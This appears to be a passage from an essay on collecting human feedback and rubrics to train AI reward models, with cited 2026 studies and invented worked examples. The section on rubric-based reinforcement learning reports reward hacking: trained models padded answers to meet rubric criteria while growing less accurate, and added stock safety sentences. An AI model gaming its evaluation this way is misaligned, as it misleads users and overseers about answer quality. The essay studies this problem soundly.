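So it matters a lot who writes the list. *RubricBench* (2026) reports an experiment in which two experienced evaluators chose the better answer in each of 100 pairs. They were right 92 per cent of the time with rubrics written by people, but 61 per cent of the time with rubrics written by the language model Gemini. A poor list can be worse than none. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) cites a test in which crudely generated rubrics lowered the accuracy of GPT-4o, an older model, from 55.6 to 42.9 per cent.

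*LegalRewardBench* (2026) used rubrics that people with legal knowledge wrote from a reference answer and the task's requirements, before anyone scored the candidate answers. This should keep whatever stands out in a particular answer from shaping the rubric. The benchmark then kept only the pairs on which a human check agreed with the automatic preference. That makes the labels more reliable, but it also discards cases in which the person noticed something missing from the rubric or overlooked something in it.

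Collecting good criteria takes work. For *Omni-Reward* (2025), three doctoral students wrote criteria in their own words. The researchers discarded 23 per cent of the items because the criteria were invalid and then another 15 per cent because the students' preferences conflicted.

#### What a rubric leaves out

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on such lists, using medical and scientific questions that each had their own rubric. Even with a strong judge checking the criteria, evaluators disagreed about whether the training had helped. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) reports that judges using the rubrics preferred the trained model on 85.8 per cent of prompts, while judges without them preferred the original model on 78.4 per cent.

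Criteria that reward an answer for including something carried about 90 per cent of the rubrics' weight. The trained model met 42.5 per cent of these, up from 27.6 per cent, by writing longer answers with more claims, but its answers became less factually correct, relevant and concise. Some criteria concerned safety, but a system can satisfy "advises the user to consult a healthcare provider" by adding a stock sentence to every answer.

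The overseer who wrote "Far too long" would have caught part of what these rubrics missed. One reason to collect both lists of criteria and comments on finished answers is that people seem to concentrate on what an answer should contain when they write a list, and on what is wrong with it when they comment.

This result calls for some caution because the judges without rubrics were also language models with their own preferences, and the link between the type of criterion and the decline in quality is only a correlation. With the strong judge, the trained model kept improving on HealthBench, a separate set of medical questions, so the training had some benefit.

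Adding criteria for what an answer should *not* contain helps only with errors that the writer foresees. *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution* (2026) describes a task in which a system assigns codes to a patient's diagnoses. One answer gave the code for an external cause as the principal diagnosis, which the coding rules forbid, but it met all four criteria because the rubric required only that the code appear. The paper recommends also checking whether the whole answer is correct. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) randomly drops criteria during training, which may make it harder for a system to cater to the judge but can't supply a criterion that nobody wrote.

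#### Rating every feature

Asking people to rate each feature separately has a related weakness, since they can't judge every feature equally well. *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (Park and Han, 2026) analysed scores that three readers gave to 24 essays by language models and six by students, using 16 criteria. The models' essays led by 18.35 points out of 100. They received the maximum score in all 72 ratings of spelling and in 70 of the 72 ratings of register (level of formality). The students did best, or tied for best, on creativity and natural phrasing, but the readers agreed only weakly on those criteria.

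There were few essays, and the readers had helped to write the rubric. Still, when a form requires a score for every feature, readers will give one even for features they can hardly agree on. Averaging the scores then hides which ones are reliable.

### How splitting an item raises its weight

Suppose a rubric for the painkiller question has two criteria of equal weight, "the dose is correct" and "the answer is easy to read". An answer that has the right dose but is hard to read scores 0.5, the same as an easy-to-read answer with the wrong dose.

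The writer now replaces the second criterion with three: the answer is short, doesn't repeat itself and has a clear layout. If each criterion has a weight of 1, the dose accounts for a quarter of the reward instead of half. Answer A drops to 0.25 and answer B, which meets all three new criteria, rises to 0.75. The overdose now gets the higher score, although nobody decided that readability matters more than before. Decision analysts know of a similar *splitting effect* in people, who tend to give a consideration more total weight when it is split into several items.

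Splitting feedback into separate rubric items also lets salience affect the reward. Features that are easy to notice and describe are also easy to divide, so a rubric may well end up with six items about style and one about the dose.

The developer can prevent this by fixing each group's total weight and then dividing it among the items, so that the three readability criteria get a third of a point each. But someone then has to decide how much readability matters relative to the dose, which is what the developer was trying to learn from overseers.

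Merged items are harder to check than separate ones. Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 cases in which the training judge had accepted a criterion that three stronger models all rejected. In 36 per cent of them, the criterion required several things and the judge accepted it when only some were met. Separate items, however, distort the weights unless the developer corrects for it.

Any weighted sum also lets one criterion compensate for another. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) warns that a response that misses a critical criterion can regain the reward by satisfying easier ones. For a lethal dose, it would be safer to make correctness a condition of any reward, so an answer with the wrong dose gets none, however readable it is.

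### Showing overseers an AI's critique

An AI can also write a list of possible faults for each answer and show it to the overseer. No one then has to foresee every fault, but the list directs her attention.

In Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, 29 developers reviewed programs with planted faults, working alone on some and starting from a review by GPT-4 on others. They found a median of 50 per cent of the planted faults either way, although GPT-4's reviews already contained 42 per cent of them on average. The developers kept 89 per cent of the points GPT-4 had made and concentrated on the lines it had mentioned. They reported more minor issues than when they worked alone, but no more serious ones. Reviewing took an average of 56 minutes with GPT-4's review and 42 without, though this difference wasn't significant.

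Current models find far more faults in code than GPT-4 did, so a critique today would probably raise the share of faults that people report. Tufano and colleagues simulated this with reviews that listed every planted fault, and developers usually kept them all. They couldn't test whether a developer given an excellent but incomplete review would find the fault the review left out. The results with GPT-4 suggest many wouldn't look for it.

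This seems to conflict with the finding that an earlier comment helped reviewers without clearly distracting them. The difference may be that a full review looks finished, while a single comment is obviously incomplete. The MBA students also stopped when they thought their lists were complete. If that explanation is right, a critique might do less harm with a warning that it probably misses something.

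Tufano and colleagues recommend that people write their own review before seeing the AI's. This takes more time, but it preserves whatever the person would have noticed alone. This order matters most if the AI learned to write critiques by matching human ones, because it may then leave out the same things as the overseer.

### Asking about what the learner doesn't know

A learner can work out which features people have taught it badly and ask only about those. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) developed such a method for robots in *Asking Smarter Questions*. In one of their tasks, a robot arm learns to carry a cup of coffee past a laptop and a person. Someone first demonstrates the task, perhaps carefully avoiding the laptop but paying little attention to how close the cup comes to the person.

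The method sorts the features into three groups. It keeps what the demonstrations taught about features that the teacher controlled well, and sets the weights of irrelevant features, such as the distance to an apple, close to zero. It treats relevant features that the teacher neglected as unknown, discarding what the demonstrations suggested about them and starting again. This is safer than Peng and colleagues' swapping rule, which would treat an unmentioned feature as irrelevant.

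The robot then shows the person pairs of movements that differ mainly in the neglected features and asks which is better. It also names the features it is unsure of and asks her to focus on them. The choice model gives each feature $l$ its own level of attention $\beta_l$:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\left(-\sum_l \beta_l\, w_l\,[\phi_l(A) - \phi_l(B)]\right)}.$$

Without the robot's message, the model treats the person as attending to all features equally. When the robot names certain features, the model sets $\beta_l$ to zero for all the others, so her choice carries no information about them.

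In simulations, starting again on the neglected features improved the learned reward by an average of 13.0 per cent over ordinary questioning after five questions. In a study with 12 people, this step and the messages each helped, and combining them helped more. Participants also found the questions easier to answer with the messages. But the researchers had told participants what the robot should take into account, and had specified the neglected features for the method. The study therefore shows that people can answer focused questions well, but it doesn't show that the method can discover what an overseer has forgotten. The method also needs a list of candidate features, and it can't ask about a feature missing from that list.

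One drawback of focused questions is that they teach the robot about one feature without showing how to balance it against the others. In the simulations with a single neglected feature, they therefore helped at first, but the learned reward got worse as more were asked. One participant wasn't sure "how much to prioritize" the named feature.

The same thing would happen with the painkiller answer. If the developer tells overseers to look only at the dose, nearly all of them will choose the answer with the correct one. Their choices will teach the learner that a correct dose is better than a wrong one, but not whether a correct dose is worth 500 extra words. To learn that, the developer must then ask overseers to compare a long answer with the right dose to a short one with the wrong dose, and point out the error so that they can weigh it.

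### Correcting the counts

A developer may prefer to keep comments open-ended and correct for what people tend to omit. The developer can do this by asking a random sample of overseers about particular features and comparing their answers with everyone else's comments. Because the sample is random, the two groups should otherwise be alike.

Let $m_j$ be the share of overseers who complain about feature $j$ without a prompt, and $a_j$ the share who complain when asked. The chance that someone with a complaint mentions it unprompted is then roughly

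$$q_j = \frac{m_j}{a_j},$$

and the developer counts each unprompted complaint $1/q_j$ times. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10,000 overseers write open comments. Of these, 3,000 complain about length and 20 about a wrong dose. In the random samples, 40 per cent say the answer is too long and 1 per cent report a wrong dose.

| Feature | Unprompted | When asked | $q_j$ | Weight of each comment | Corrected count |
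|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 30% | 40% | 0.75 | 1.33 | 4,000 |
| Dose | 0.2% | 1% | 0.2 | 5 | 100 |

Complaints about length outnumber complaints about doses by 150 to 1 before the correction and by 40 to 1 after it. The corrected totals only reproduce the sample results, but the developer can now give more weight to individual comments on thousands of answers that nobody was asked about.

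The method depends on $a_j$ being right, and it can be too high or too low. People may agree with whatever is on a form. In the 2010 experiments, both the doctoral students and the MBA students ticked about 64 per cent of the objectives on their master lists. Many of these probably did matter to them, but a developer should also ask overseers about doses known to be correct and subtract the false alarms. Prompted overseers also miss faults. Fewer than half of the reviewers looking for security faults found the exposed data. If prompted overseers catch only half of the wrong doses, each unprompted comment about a dose should count ten times instead of five.

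Large weights also magnify the effect of chance. If overseers mention a fault only once in 100 times, a single mistaken comment counts as 100 complaints. The comments overseers make may also not represent the ones they leave out. Overseers who report a wrong dose have probably seen an obvious one, such as a litre of syrup. Giving those comments five times the weight teaches the learner more about obvious errors but not much about subtle ones, such as misplaced decimal points.

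If nobody ever mentions a feature, $q_j$ is zero and there is nothing to reweight. If the developer hasn't thought of the feature either, they can't ask about it. Even a perfect correction would show only how often overseers object to something, not how much it matters to them.

### Estimating how many faults remain

Two reviewers who work separately can provide an estimate of what both have missed. Suppose the first finds 8 faults in a long answer, the second finds 6, and 4 of these are the same. The second reviewer found 4 of the first one's 8 faults, so she seems to catch about half of what is there. If her 6 faults are half of the total, there are 12. Together the two have found 10, which leaves 2 that neither has seen. In general, if the reviewers find $n_1$ and $n_2$ faults and share $m$, the estimate is

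$$\hat N = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m} = \frac{8 \times 6}{4} = 12.$$

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next.

The estimate assumes that the second reviewer is no more likely to find a fault the first reviewer found than any other fault. Salience breaks this assumption. Suppose the answer contains 25 faults, 5 obvious and 20 hidden. The first reviewer finds all 5 obvious faults and 3 hidden ones. The second finds 4 obvious faults and 2 hidden ones. If they find hidden faults at random, there is a 72 per cent chance that they have no hidden fault in common. In that case, the counts are again 8, 6 and 4, and the estimate is still 12, although 15 faults remain unseen.

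The size of the error depends on how far the reviewers' chances of noticing a fault rise and fall together. If the first reviewer notices fault $i$ with probability $p_i$ and the second with probability $q_i$, then for large numbers of faults

$$\hat N \approx N \times \frac{\bar p\,\bar q}{\bar p\,\bar q + \mathrm{cov}(p, q)},$$

where the bars denote averages over all $N$ faults. When both reviewers tend to notice the same faults, the covariance is positive and the estimate is too low. It is too high if they specialise, for example because one checks doses and the other checks tone. Giving reviewers different instructions is a good way to find more faults, but it makes this estimate useless.

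Showing both reviewers the same AI critique makes their findings overlap more. Tufano and colleagues found that developers who started from an AI's review reported more similar kinds of issues than those who worked alone. This overlap would lower the estimate of how many faults remain in the answer, even though the reviewers had become less likely to find new ones.

A developer also can't use the number of comments to check coverage. According to *Does Order Matter?* (2026), files near the top of a code change get more review comments but are also disproportionately associated with bugs that surface later. Reviewers may be commenting on style or asking for clarification, so a passage with many comments may still contain a serious fault.

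Faults that neither reviewer could notice don't affect the estimate. The counts would be 8, 6 and 4 whether the answer contained 2 such faults or 200.
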